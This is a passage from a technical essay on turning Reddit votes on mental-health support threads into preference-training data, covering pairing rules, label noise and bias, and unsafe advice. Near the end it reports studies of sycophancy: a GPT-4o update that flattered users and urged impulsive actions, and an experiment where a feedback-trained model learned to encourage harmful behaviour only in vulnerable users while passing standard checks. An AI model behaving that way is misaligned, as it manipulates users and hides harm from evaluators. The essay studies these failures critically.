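In the nurse's thread, the estimate for C over B is $34/66 = 0.515$, so the pair stays in the data but trains the model to make almost no distinction between the two responses. The estimate is 0.94 for A over D and 0.59 for A over C. These estimates seem to summarize the scores sensibly, and they avoid the sudden jump created by a margin of 15, which counts a difference of 15 fully and ignores a difference of 14.

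Cho and colleagues define $v_1$ and $v_2$ as non-negative numbers of votes, but for Reddit comments they insert the net scores from SHP, which are not counts of votes in a contest between two replies. The formula is meant to capture the amount of evidence, yet with net scores it can give the same result for a handful of votes as for hundreds that nearly cancel out.

The formula fails when a score is negative. It gives a probability of $49/47$ for A against E and 3 for D against E, both greater than 1. A researcher working with raw scores would have to exclude comments with negative scores or set those scores to zero, and either choice loses the information that readers disliked them.

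The estimate also doesn't account for when each response was posted. A gets 0.59 against C whether it leads because of its wording or because it was posted earlier. This matters less in Cho and colleagues' experiments than it would for someone who applied the formula to a whole thread, because the pairs in SHP have already passed the timestamp rule.

### Popular comments against the model's own writing

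The peer-support datasets follow the raw score order less closely. Kim and colleagues first removed comments by the original poster and comments shorter than 20 characters, which excludes the one-word reply "hugs". For SFT, they took up to three of the highest-scoring comments on each post, provided that each had a score of at least 2, which requires only one net upvote from other readers. This gave them 42,503 examples. In the nurse's thread, the selected comments would be A, C and B.

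The rule for preference pairs is much stricter. Kim and colleagues took the top 2% of comments by score as chosen and the bottom 15% as rejected, and paired comments from the same thread if their scores differed by at least 15. The resulting pairs depend on whether the percentages apply to each thread or to the whole dataset. If they apply to each thread, 2% is at least one whole comment only in threads with 50 or more comments. Smaller threads would require rounding up, and the nurse's thread would then give one pair, A over E. If they apply to the whole dataset, the percentages become fixed cut-off scores. A, B and C might all be above the upper cut-off, and if only E is below the lower one, the nurse's thread gives three pairs.

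Readers did not necessarily dislike the comments in the bottom 15%. If scores on r/SuicideWatch were distributed as in Pew's figures for all of Reddit, roughly a third of these comments would have positive scores. The margin of 15 ensures that the chosen comment was popular, but the rejected comment may have been neglected rather than bad.

Kim and colleagues then added a second kind of pair. They had the SFT-trained model write a reply and paired it, as the rejected response, with each of the two highest-scoring human comments. For the nurse's post, A and C are each chosen over the model's reply. The two kinds total 4,390 pairs. The added pairs are meant to help the model distinguish comments that the community strongly endorses from weaker alternatives.

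No reader voted on the model's reply, so the label rests on the assumption that a popular comment is better than whatever the model writes. That may often be false. Even if the model's reply contained both D's question and C's suggestion, it would still be rejected in favor of A.

A model can also learn to tell the two responses in a pair of this kind apart by recognizing which one a human wrote. B's story about the commenter's own night shifts clearly identifies it as human, and a model that learns from such pairs may learn to tell similar stories, which would be untrue coming from a model. Askell and colleagues ran into the same problem earlier. In an experiment on computer code, they took both the correct and the incorrect samples from models so that the task would not become telling human code from machine code. For Reddit, they also tried pairing a human comment with a model's imitation.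 Those pairs transferred better to two of their tests, but they suspected that this was because the tests themselves contained text written by models.

Kim and colleagues made another set of pairs without using votes. Paid participants rated responses to the same post on readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. The responses were a Reddit comment, a reply from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and a reply from the researchers' own model. The researchers averaged the five ratings, labelled the response with the higher average as chosen, and discarded ties. Filtering out conflicting cases left 675 pairs.

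This rule requires no minimum gap between the two averages, and averaging lets a high rating on one quality make up for a low rating on another. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 5, and one response gets 5, 5, 5 and 4 for the first four qualities but only 2 for safety. Its average is 4.2, so it is chosen over a response that gets 4 for everything. A researcher who wants safety to come first could require the chosen response to be rated at least as safe as the rejected one.

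### Replies that nobody voted on

Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, went further and wrote new text for both the chosen and the rejected responses. They built their dataset, COPES, from posts on mental health subreddits between 2011 and 2021. They kept posts with at least three comments, and removed comments that were shorter than five words, controversial, collapsed or below a net score of 1. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to select posts that sought peer support. A further check for missing information left 4,455 posts, and 3,118 of these were used for training.

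For the chosen response, GPT-4.1 summarised the comments on a post into a single reply, with instructions to leave out repetition, avoid generic openings and keep a natural tone. For the rejected response, it wrote an unhelpful reply based on the same thread, using one or more of 11 strategies described in research on harmful support, including emotional invalidation, misguided positivity and social undermining. Chandra and colleagues had first tried summarising downvoted comments, but found them unreliable.

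For the nurse, the chosen response would combine A, B, C and D and leave out E. Votes hardly matter here, since a comment fails the test only if other readers downvote it more often than they upvote it. D's question is as likely to get into the summary as A's encouragement, although A has 46 more points. This rule removes most of the advantage of early and popular comments, more than any other rule here does.

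The model learns from a summary that no one in the community approved. Readers approved of single comments, and a summary can lose what they liked about them. B's experience of night shifts is less convincing when it is merged with advice from three strangers who may never have worked one. Comments can also contradict each other. If one person advises the nurse to talk to her partner tonight and another advises her to wait for a free weekend, GPT-4.1 has to pick one, blend them or offer both, and its own tendencies will determine which it does.

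The rejected response E is a fair example of emotional invalidation, and a model should certainly learn not to write it. But most comments on a support forum are neither cruel nor dismissive, and it is harder to tell an adequate reply from a good one. Pairs with a deliberately bad reply contain little information about that difference.

Comment A complicates any comparison of the rules because telling a crying nurse that she is stronger than she knows could be read as misguided positivity. It is the best comment in the thread under the rules based on votes, but a reply like it might serve as the rejected response in COPES.

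### Ranking by label confidence

Alghamdi and colleagues combined votes with two judgements about the text. They describe the result as ranking comments by label confidence, but it is a sum of three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

$$S = m\,(p + q + r).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a comment is effective support, as estimated by a classifier the researchers trained on their combined labels, $q$ is a sentiment model's output for the comment, and $r$ is the comment's percentile by votes among the comments on the same post. The factor $m$ is −1 if readers disliked the comment or Reddit flags it as controversial, and 1 otherwise. The researchers ranked about 33,000 comments this way and used the highest-ranked as chosen responses and the lowest-ranked as rejected ones.

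Suppose the classifier and the sentiment model give A's slogan low scores of 0.55 and 0.60. A has the most votes, so its percentile is 1 and its total is 2.15. D ranks fourth of five, so its percentile is 0.4, but if the models give it 0.90 each, its total is 2.20 and it beats A. The percentile also makes small threads usable, because a comment only needs to do well relative to others in its thread. However, it hides the size of a lead. The percentile rises by 0.2 from B to C and again from C to A, although the first gap is 2 points and the second is 15.

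How much this improves on votes depends on the classifier. It correctly classified 76% of comments it had not seen, but about 67% of all the labelled comments were positive, so a program that always answered "effective" would be almost as accurate. Votes were also one of the three signals behind the labels the classifier learned from, so they affect $S$ twice. The poster's gratitude affects $S$ only indirectly, through the same labels, so Alghamdi and colleagues could rank comments that the poster never answered.

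The factor $m$ moves badly received comments to the bottom, as intended, but multiplying by −1 also reverses their order. Suppose E's three numbers add up to 0.6, so that its final score is −0.6. A sixth person gently suggests that the nurse ask for a different rota, and readers split over it because some of them once lost shifts that way. The classifier gives this comment high numbers, which add up to 2.0, so its final score is −2.0. The considerate suggestion therefore ranks as the worst comment in the thread, below E's dismissal. Subtracting a fixed penalty, such as 3, would have moved both comments to the bottom and kept them in the right order.

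### Doing without votes

Researchers can also leave votes out of the labels altogether. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model on a limited number of human comparisons and let it label the remaining pairs. They multiply the loss for each pair by

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(g) - 0.5\big),$$

where $g$ is the difference between the small model's scores for the two replies. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a difference of 3 gives a weight of 0.91.

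This resembles VPO's soft label but treats doubtful pairs differently. When VPO puts the probability at one half, the pair trains the model to rate both replies about equally, whereas a pair that the small model scores equally has a weight of zero and no effect. Afzali and colleagues worked with general data on helpful and harmless responses, not with support forums. For peer support, the method could extend a few thousand comparisons by counsellors to a much larger dataset, but the small model can strongly favour the wrong reply, especially for posts unlike those the counsellors saw.

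Another approach starts from the comments a community accepts, meaning those that members write and moderators leave up. Acceptance alone doesn't produce pairs, since all five comments on the nurse's post are still up. One way to rank replies is to convert each accepted comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find where the comments on similar posts cluster. Of two possible replies to a new post, the one closer to such a cluster counts as better. This method doesn't need votes, so the order in which comments were posted and the number of people reading matter much less. It would also suit small forums or forums without voting, where requiring a margin of 15 would leave no pairs.

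But closeness to a cluster measures how typical a reply is. If most people answer posts like the nurse's with encouragement, A is close to the centre, and D's question about how long this has been going on may be far from it. Votes at least allow an unusual comment to win. Acceptance is also only as reliable as the moderation, because a harmful comment no moderator has noticed looks the same as a comment a moderator has read and approved. On a forum with only a few volunteer moderators, they will miss some harmful comments.

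### Consent and deleted posts

All these datasets contain the words of people who wrote to ask for help or to give it, not to train a model. The usual precaution is to leave out what they have since deleted. Askell and colleagues removed deleted comments, and Chandra and colleagues removed deleted posts, but both took their data from Pushshift, a separate archive of Reddit that can keep a copy after someone deletes the original. Alghamdi and colleagues excluded everything that users had deleted by January 2024, and replaced usernames, links and the names of subreddits with placeholders. A post deleted after such a date remains in the dataset, and its effect on a model already trained on it can't easily be removed. Placeholders don't guarantee anonymity, since searching for a distinctive sentence may be enough to find the post. Alghamdi and colleagues state that Reddit's terms permit research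 with public data, while acknowledging the ethical implications of using such sensitive content. Permission to study posts does not necessarily cover training a model on them and releasing it to others, so a team that plans to do both should check the terms for each. Even if the terms allow both, that doesn't mean the people who wrote the posts were asked.

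## Errors in the labels and what training does with them

Any pairing rule will label the wrong comment as chosen in some pairs. By a modest standard, a label is wrong if readers would prefer the other comment when shown both together, in random order and with the scores hidden. This standard leaves open whether the comment readers prefer is better for the poster.

Label noise is error unrelated to the text of the comments, such as the error Reddit introduces when it fuzzes scores. Systematic bias follows a feature of the text, as when long comments collect more votes than readers would give them in a side-by-side comparison. Because DPO trains a model only on the text and the labels, the model can learn a bias as easily as a real preference, while label noise gives it no pattern to learn.

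### Random flips and biased flips

Suppose that in 90% of pairs readers prefer a reply that asks the poster a question to one that doesn't, and that random errors flip 20% of the labels. The question gets the label if readers preferred it and the label survived, or if they didn't and the label flipped:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

Over many pairs of this type, the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ equals the share of labels that favour the question, so the model learns a $\beta\Delta$ equal to the log-odds of that share. Clean labels would give $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and the noisy ones give $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The learned preference is about half its true strength, but the model still favours the question.

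Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the general rule. For a true preference $p$ and a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the share of labels the model sees is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p),$$

which rearranges to $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, noise pulls every preference towards one half and pushes none across it.

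Even with a correction for noise, noisy labels require more data than clean ones to reach the same error bound. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of their noise-corrected method that grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels therefore takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. By this estimate, the 4,390 pairs that Kim and colleagues built from r/SuicideWatch would be equivalent to about 1,600 clean ones if 20% of their labels were flipped. These figures are only a rough guide because the proof assumes a simplified kind of model.

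Experiments show the same gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with random errors in 25% of their labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, and those with errors in 50% scored 0.757. Only completely random labels brought the score close to chance, at 0.532.

Bias behaves differently. If readers like two comments equally but the longer one is labelled as preferred 60% of the time, the model learns log-odds of 0.41 in favour of length when the correct value is 0. Collecting more pairs makes this worse, because the preference for length becomes harder to mistake for chance. The 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 pairs, but only half a point with 10,000.

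Biased errors can also reverse a preference at an error rate where random errors would not. Suppose readers prefer the shorter comment in 60% of pairs, but 40% of the labels that should favour it go to the longer one. Then 24% of all labels are wrong, and only 36% favour the shorter comment. If the same share of labels were flipped at random, 55% would still favour it.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error. They flipped some of the labels in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses, either at random or in a way that favored shorter responses, and trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the result. They then measured how often the model ranked test pairs correctly. At a flip rate of 20%, DPO scored 62.9% with random flips and 54.3% with length-dependent ones, where guessing would score 50%.

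Some systematic errors do little damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested errors that shifted the ratings systematically, and performance hardly changed. Reddit's automatic upvote for each commenter cancels out because it adds one point to both comments in a pair. To do much damage, a bias has to favour one of the two replies, and the favoured reply has to be recognisable from the text.

Posting time favours some replies over others but isn't in the text a model learns from, so a head start acts mostly as noise. It becomes a bias to the extent that early comments have textual features in common. They may be shorter or more general, for instance, because people wrote them quickly. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, check for both kinds of influence in a dataset of votes and professional verdicts on stories, jokes,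 code and other work. One test covers signals from outside the text, such as the time of day of a post, and another covers text features that merely accompany something else, as first-person language may accompany a popular genre.

### How votes go wrong

The most obvious source of noise is too few votes. If each voter picks one of two comments and 60% of all readers would pick the first, the second still gets more votes 32% of the time with five voters, but only about 2% of the time with 101. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* found that most Reddit comments never receive any votes, so many labels probably come from only a few people's votes.

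Voters also influence each other. This influence is hard to measure by observation because a comment with a high score may keep getting upvotes simply because it is good, as Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, therefore randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news site. According to MIT News, the site resembled Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably and raised final ratings by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who corrected it, and the two effects cancelled out.

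The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. None of these topics is much like a request for support, so the size of the effect on a support forum is unknown.

*Rating Effects* reports a similar experiment on more than 96,000 Reddit comments, with different results. A random upvote shifted the distribution of final scores but didn't significantly change the average, while a random downvote cut the average by 37.4%. The likely reason is how Reddit displays comments. In a long thread, one downvote may be enough to push a comment out of the 200 that readers see by default, and in a shorter thread, the collapsing of low-scoring comments could have a similar effect. The site in the other experiment sorted comments by date, so votes there couldn't change a comment's position.

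The researchers in both experiments assigned the first vote at random, so the errors it caused were pure noise. Real first votes come from people who liked something about the comment, perhaps at a glance, and herding then adds more votes to comments with that kind of quick appeal.

Labels can be biased toward longer or shorter comments. In the Reddit data that Cho and colleagues used to test VPO, the method that turns vote counts into soft labels, chosen comments with a clear vote lead had an average length of 529, compared with 462 for those with a narrow lead. On mental health subreddits, Alghamdi and colleagues report that comments labelled as ineffective support were about 20 words longer than the effective ones. However, their published averages for each subreddit, weighted by the number of comments, suggest a gap of only about 4 words (71 against 66), and their labels combine votes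 with the poster's reactions. A researcher would have to measure the direction of the bias in each dataset before correcting for it.

There is less evidence on the effect of an author's reputation. Personal ties probably matter less on Reddit than on a social network, since *Rating Effects* found that over 99.9% of comments answered someone the commenter had never answered before. But readers of a support forum may recognise its regulars, and if those regulars share turns of phrase, a model can learn to associate the phrases with approval. Comments that are already prominent also gain visibility by means other than votes. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) examined 30,000 answers from Reddit's AI search and found that the search strongly favoured such comments.

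### Rated quality and upvotes on mental health forums

In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) compared votes with rated quality in 11 subreddits about common mental health disorders. They kept only posts with a topic tag and at least ten direct comments, which left 96,123 posts and 3,156,070 comments from June 2005 to December 2023.

OpenAI's GPT-4 rated every comment from 1 to 10 on seven criteria: relevance to the post, clarity of language, empathy, encouragement, actionable suggestions, personal resonance, and fit with the poster's cultural norms. The composite score, used here as the measure of quality, is the average of the seven ratings, so a comment that comforts the poster but gives no advice loses points even if the poster wanted none. Ye and colleagues cite other work in which language models' ratings agreed with people's, but they don't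 report comparing GPT-4's ratings of these comments with human ratings.

Comments near the top of a thread were hardly better than the rest. The highest-ranked comment had an average composite score of 5.63, and most comments scored around 5 or 6. If Reddit had sorted by composite score, the top comment would have averaged 7.83, or 39% higher. This 39% gap exaggerates the problem, because the best-rated of ten or more comments will always have a high rating, partly because of errors in GPT-4's ratings.

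The correlation between a comment's rank and its composite score is more informative. Higher-ranked comments scored better, but the correlation was only 0.08 in magnitude. If ranks and scores followed a joint normal distribution, the higher-ranked of two comments would have the better score about 53% of the time. Votes and ratings should agree more often on pairs with a wide margin, but probably not often enough to make votes a good substitute for these ratings.

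Ye and colleagues found that, excluding comments from Reddit's own bots, 4.35% of comments arrived within half an hour of the post. These scored lower on all seven criteria than comments from the next half hour. After the first hour, quality stayed level apart from slight rises in empathy and personal resonance. Yet the first 30% of comments on a post received more than their share of upvotes.

Early comments inevitably have some advantage because they have more time to collect votes. To measure this advantage, the researchers simulated voters who arrive at an even pace and choose at random among the comments already posted. Early comments won in the simulation too, but by less than in the real data. The researchers attribute the difference to readers paying more attention to comments higher up the page, which tend to be the early ones.

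The weaker early comments were the 4.35% posted in the first half hour, but the extra votes went to the first 30%. Most comments that gained from being early were therefore no worse than later ones, and for them the head start is closer to noise than to bias. The study shows how much weaker the earliest comments were only as a curve, and with millions of comments even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

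When Ye and colleagues put comments with tied vote scores in random order, the top tenth under each post rated higher than the next tenth on every criterion. Reddit lists the older of two tied comments first, and ties are common. In that order, the top tenth had lower composite ratings than the next tenth, mainly because they rated lower on empathy, encouragement and personal resonance. Two comments with tied vote scores can't form a preference pair, so the order of ties affects what readers see but not what a model learns.

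### The rejected side is weaker

Low-scoring comments are often neglected rather than disliked, so labels on the rejected side deserve less trust. Alghamdi and colleagues had three subject experts judge 564 comments on 141 posts from RedditESS. The experts agreed with 94.68% of the "effective support" labels but only 27.30% of the "ineffective support" labels, judging the rest of those comments supportive. Their agreement with each other was moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

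These rates can be used to estimate label errors in preference pairs. If each pair took its chosen comment from the effective group and its rejected comment from the ineffective group, and errors in the two groups were independent, the experts would confirm both labels in about 26% of pairs. They would call both comments supportive in 69%, and in only 4% would they call the chosen comment unsupportive and the rejected one supportive.

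The 69% may still be useful, because DPO only needs the chosen reply to be better than the rejected one. The experts also ranked the four comments they saw on each post, and they mostly placed those labelled effective first or second and the others third or fourth. The labels evidently contain a real order, even though "ineffective" is often the wrong word. But the two replies have equal weight in $\Delta$, so the loss pushes the rejected comment down as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. When both are supportive, part of the training discourages the model from writing something the experts would have approved of.

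The RedditESS labels combine votes with the poster's own words, so the check doesn't show how well votes would do alone. Chandra and colleagues provide some evidence on votes alone. They abandoned downvoted comments as a source of rejected responses for COPES because the downvotes often reflected engagement rather than relevance. They report this as an impression from early experiments and give no figures.

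### What each remedy removes

A minimum margin is meant to remove leads that arise by chance, but how well it works depends on how many people vote. If readers like two comments equally and each voter backs one at random, a lead of 15 or more arises in 0.4% of cases with 25 voters and in about 45% with 400. A fixed margin of 15 is far stricter than necessary in a quiet thread and almost useless in a very busy one. A margin that grew with the square root of the number of votes would work better, but Reddit doesn't publish that number. A margin also does nothing about bias, and the lengths of 462 and 529 suggest that it can select for longer comments.

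Timestamp rules remove the head start of earlier comments but discard about half the pairs or more. Because the chosen comment is always the later of the two, a model could learn habits of late commenters, such as opening with "like others have said", as marks of quality. But the rushed comments of the first half hour now appear mostly as rejected replies, which is appropriate if Ye and colleagues' ratings are right.

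Filtering out comments that Reddit flags as controversial removes those whose upvotes and downvotes nearly cancel. This discards little data, but it removes sound advice when readers are divided over it. It also leaves in comments that readers overlooked, which probably account for more of the errors on the rejected side.

Soft labels keep all the pairs and reduce the influence of close votes. Noise-robust losses try to achieve something similar without vote counts, using a single flip rate for the whole dataset. With $L(c, r)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $L(r, c)$ for the loss with the labels swapped, two of them are

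$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(c, r) + \varepsilon\,L(r, c), \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(c, r) - \varepsilon\,L(r, c)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses the same soft label for every pair. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the loss computed with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, whereas cDPO adds it. Averaged over random flips, this exactly cancels the effect of the wrong labels and leaves the DPO loss on clean labels.

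With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, the losses lead to these log-odds in the two examples from the beginning of the section:

| | Random flips: 90% prefer the question, 74% of labels do | Length bias: readers are indifferent, 60% of labels favour the longer comment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 2.20 | 0 |
| DPO | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| cDPO | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| rDPO | 2.20 | 0.69 |

Robust DPO fully restores a preference that noise had weakened. It also strengthens a bias, because its formula assumes that any imbalance in the labels reflects a stronger preference that noise has weakened. Conservative DPO weakens both the preference and the bias, and neither loss distinguishes between them.

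*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced another loss for flipped labels, Dr. DPO, which adjusts how much each pair counts. In Cho, Kim and Kim's experiment, it did slightly better than DPO when 20% of labels were flipped at random (64.2% against 62.9%). When the flips depended on length, it fell to 49.2%, worse than DPO and no better than guessing. Their method, GAPO, reduces the influence of pairs whose ranking is easily changed by small shifts in the model's weights, and it held up best under both kinds of error. This result is encouraging, but it comes from GAPO's developers, who tested it on one small model.

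Cho and colleagues tested several of these losses on real Reddit votes. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model after SFT alone, and the table shows how often the trained model won:

| Training | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9% | 42.1% |
| cDPO, flip rate 0.1 | 49.5% | 42.3% |
| cDPO, flip rate 0.3 | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| rDPO, flip rate 0.1 | 50.4% | 36.5% |
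| rDPO, flip rate 0.3 | 50.2% | 39.6% |
| VPO's version of DPO | 53.4% | 51.8% |

The uncertainty is about ±2 points, so most of the Pythia results are too close to distinguish. LLaMA did worse after plain DPO on votes than after SFT alone, and worse still after rDPO. The losses that most limited how strongly the model learned the preferences did best. We would expect this if the votes contained biases that rDPO amplified, but it also fits Cho and colleagues' own explanation that DPO keeps widening the gap between the two replies until the model overfits.

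A constant flip rate doesn't suit votes very well. Chowdhury and colleagues assume the rate is known and in practice tune it by trial and error. If chance alone makes the label wrong 32% of the time with five voters and 2% of the time with 101, no single rate fits both. VPO's soft labels adapt to each pair, which may be why they did better. They also gave more weight to pairs with a clear lead in votes, where the chosen comments were longer. The resulting models wrote longer responses than those trained with plain DPO.

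Removing a known bias directly is difficult because training can exploit another in its place. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its responses got shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. With length penalized, training had instead increased another feature that the reward model scored highly. Of 30 published works on removing such biases, none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of shift. Lamparth and colleagues recommend examining the trained model's responses and tracking several features at once. On a support forum, reassurance would be one feature to track, since a model penalized for length might raise its score by sounding more certain that everything will be fine.

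All these corrections work better with some labels that are free of the bias. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that random noise can be averaged away, but correcting a bias takes information about the true preferences. To check votes, a researcher could show forum members a few hundred pairs of comments in random order and without scores. With 400 pairs, the estimated error rate of the votes would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. Comparing the error rate when the longer comment won the vote with the rate when the shorter one won would show whether length biases votes in that forum, and in which direction. This check would not reveal dangerous advice that members approve of, because it uses their preferences as the standard.

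## Unsafe advice that votes reward or fail to mark

Readers can approve of dangerous advice or fail to notice it, but the case for training on votes depends on the advice they approve being safe.

### Four kinds of unsafe advice

Suppose a cook who lost his job in spring posts that he has barely slept for two months. In the last line he mentions that he has stopped making plans because he doesn't see the point any more. A comment on this post is unsafe if a clinician would expect it to expose him or someone else to serious harm when he follows it or relies on it. This can happen in four ways:

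| Kind | What the comment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of harm | Supports something likely to hurt the poster or another person | Recommends a few drinks every evening to get to sleep |
| Wrong medical claim | States something false about an illness, a medicine or a treatment | Assures him that months of poor sleep can't affect his health |
| Discouragement from care | Steers him away from people who could help | Tells him that doctors can do nothing about sleep |
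| Missed crisis | Ignores a sign of serious danger in the post | Jokes about night-time television and passes over the last line |

An unsafe comment can be kind, and the joke about television could be the warmest reply in the thread. The same joke would be safe under a post without that last line, so nobody can recognise a missed crisis from the comment alone.

Clinicians will disagree about some cases. A commenter who says a sleeping tablet left her groggy is not discouraging care, and one who gently asks the cook what he meant by his last line has noticed the crisis, even if she gives no hotline number. The standard is still a clinician's judgement of a comment's likely effect, which may differ from how safe the comment seems to other readers.

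Votes also contain no information about how serious a comment's flaws are. DPO gives a pair the same weight whether its chosen comment is dangerous or slightly clumsy.

### Communities that approve of harm

The clearest examples of harmful approval come from pro-eating-disorder communities, where people support one another in disordered eating. *A content analysis of an online pro-eating disorder community on Reddit* (Sowles, McLeary and colleagues, 2018) describes such communities as a refuge for people ambivalent about treatment. The study examined 125 comments and 115 replies from four weeks of discussion for signs of disordered behaviour and support for it.

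Pro–eating disorder communities give their members real support, but that support contributes to the harm. *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss* summarises earlier research in which members felt less alone with a stigmatised condition. The same research linked participation to more disordered behaviour and less willingness to seek help, and suggested that members receive support only if they follow the group's unhealthy norms.

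This makes supportive language hard to interpret. *Changes in Language Style and Topics in an Online Eating Disorder Community* reports that expressions of support became more frequent at the beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic. That support may have gone to people directly affected by the pandemic, people who wanted help with their condition, or people who wanted to lose weight by harmful methods. Vocabulary isn't enough to distinguish these cases, since comments in a pro-eating-disorder forum and a weight-loss forum on Reddit used largely the same words, but in contexts that implied different goals.

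In a community with a harmful norm, the votes accurately record that members find the top comment supportive, and a side-by-side comparison would confirm the label. Removing noise and correcting for length would only help the model learn that norm more accurately.

Less extreme communities can have norms of this kind too. Suppose the cook posts on a forum whose members pride themselves on managing their sleep without doctors. A reply saying that everyone there has done fine without a sleep clinic gets 40 points, while a reply recommending the clinic ends up at −2. Similarly, members of a forum for people giving up a drug could consider only those who take no medication truly recovered, and vote down anyone who speaks well of a prescribed treatment.

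The main protection is the choice of forum. Kim and colleagues warn that votes from communities that reward harmful behaviour could reinforce it in a model, and advise researchers to examine a community's norms and moderation first. None of the 55 subreddits that Chandra and colleagues used for COPES is devoted to eating disorders. Language models may be able to help with this screening. *Large Language Models Help Reveal Unhealthy Diet and Body Concerns* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses them to study online eating disorder communities.

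### Replies that feel good to read

Voters can also reward unsafe comments without sharing any harmful norm. Suppose the joke about night-time television gets 52 points from the cook's readers, and the question about his last line gets 2. Those who upvoted the joke need not have thought that anyone should ignore the last line. They liked the joke, and the question was uncomfortable to read and gave them nothing. But DPO on these votes would train the model to prefer the joke, even though it missed the crisis.

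Kim and colleagues concede that upvotes may reflect "what feels good to bystanders" rather than what helps the person in distress. No one knows how often this produces unsafe labels on support forums. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of feedback, in which people rate replies addressed to them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably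 contributed, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Those who tried it in a small test seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the positive results. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. In its first statement, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and forum votes are feedback of the same kind.

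Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested what repeated training on users' ratings does to a model. They used a language model to simulate users who talked to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and rated its replies. The researchers trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated the cycle. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each reply rather than a pair of replies to compare.

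In one setting, simulated users told the model about a personal problem, such as being tempted by substance use. At first, all of them gave good ratings to replies that supported what they were tempted to do. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then had only some users reward such replies, while the others rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. It behaved appropriately with everyone else, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity no longer differed from the original model's. The vulnerable users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers left that out.

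These results came from simulated users whom the researchers had set up to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of real users would behave similarly. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead real human raters, though with less at stake. Problematic behaviour increased with model size, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

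Crowd votes differ from these ratings in ways that make them safer. Readers voted on comments that people had already written, so a model trained on the archive can't try out new replies to see what gets votes. (Kim and colleagues later trained their model on participants' ratings of its own replies, which is closer to the simulated loop, but they did this for only one round, with 675 pairs.) Calm readers may also vote down something a poster in distress would have welcomed. And since the model has no information about individual voters, it can only learn what pleases them on average.

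The model does have the post, however, and can learn to answer some kinds of poster badly. Suppose 2% of the 4,390 vote-based pairs from r/SuicideWatch, about 88, come from posts that hint at a crisis in the same indirect way. Suppose also that the chosen comment in each of these pairs does not address the hint, and that no other pairs contradict them. A model could learn to ignore that kind of hint while answering nearly everyone else well, and this would barely affect its average scores.

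### Comments that moderators remove

Some unsafe comments never reach the training data. Suppose someone rudely recommends an unsafe combination of sleep remedies to the cook, and a moderator removes the comment within the hour. This protects the cook and keeps the model from imitating the comment during SFT, but it also means the comment can't serve as a rejected reply in DPO. DPO directly lowers the probability only of the rejected replies in its data, so whether the model would write something like this depends mostly on its earlier training.

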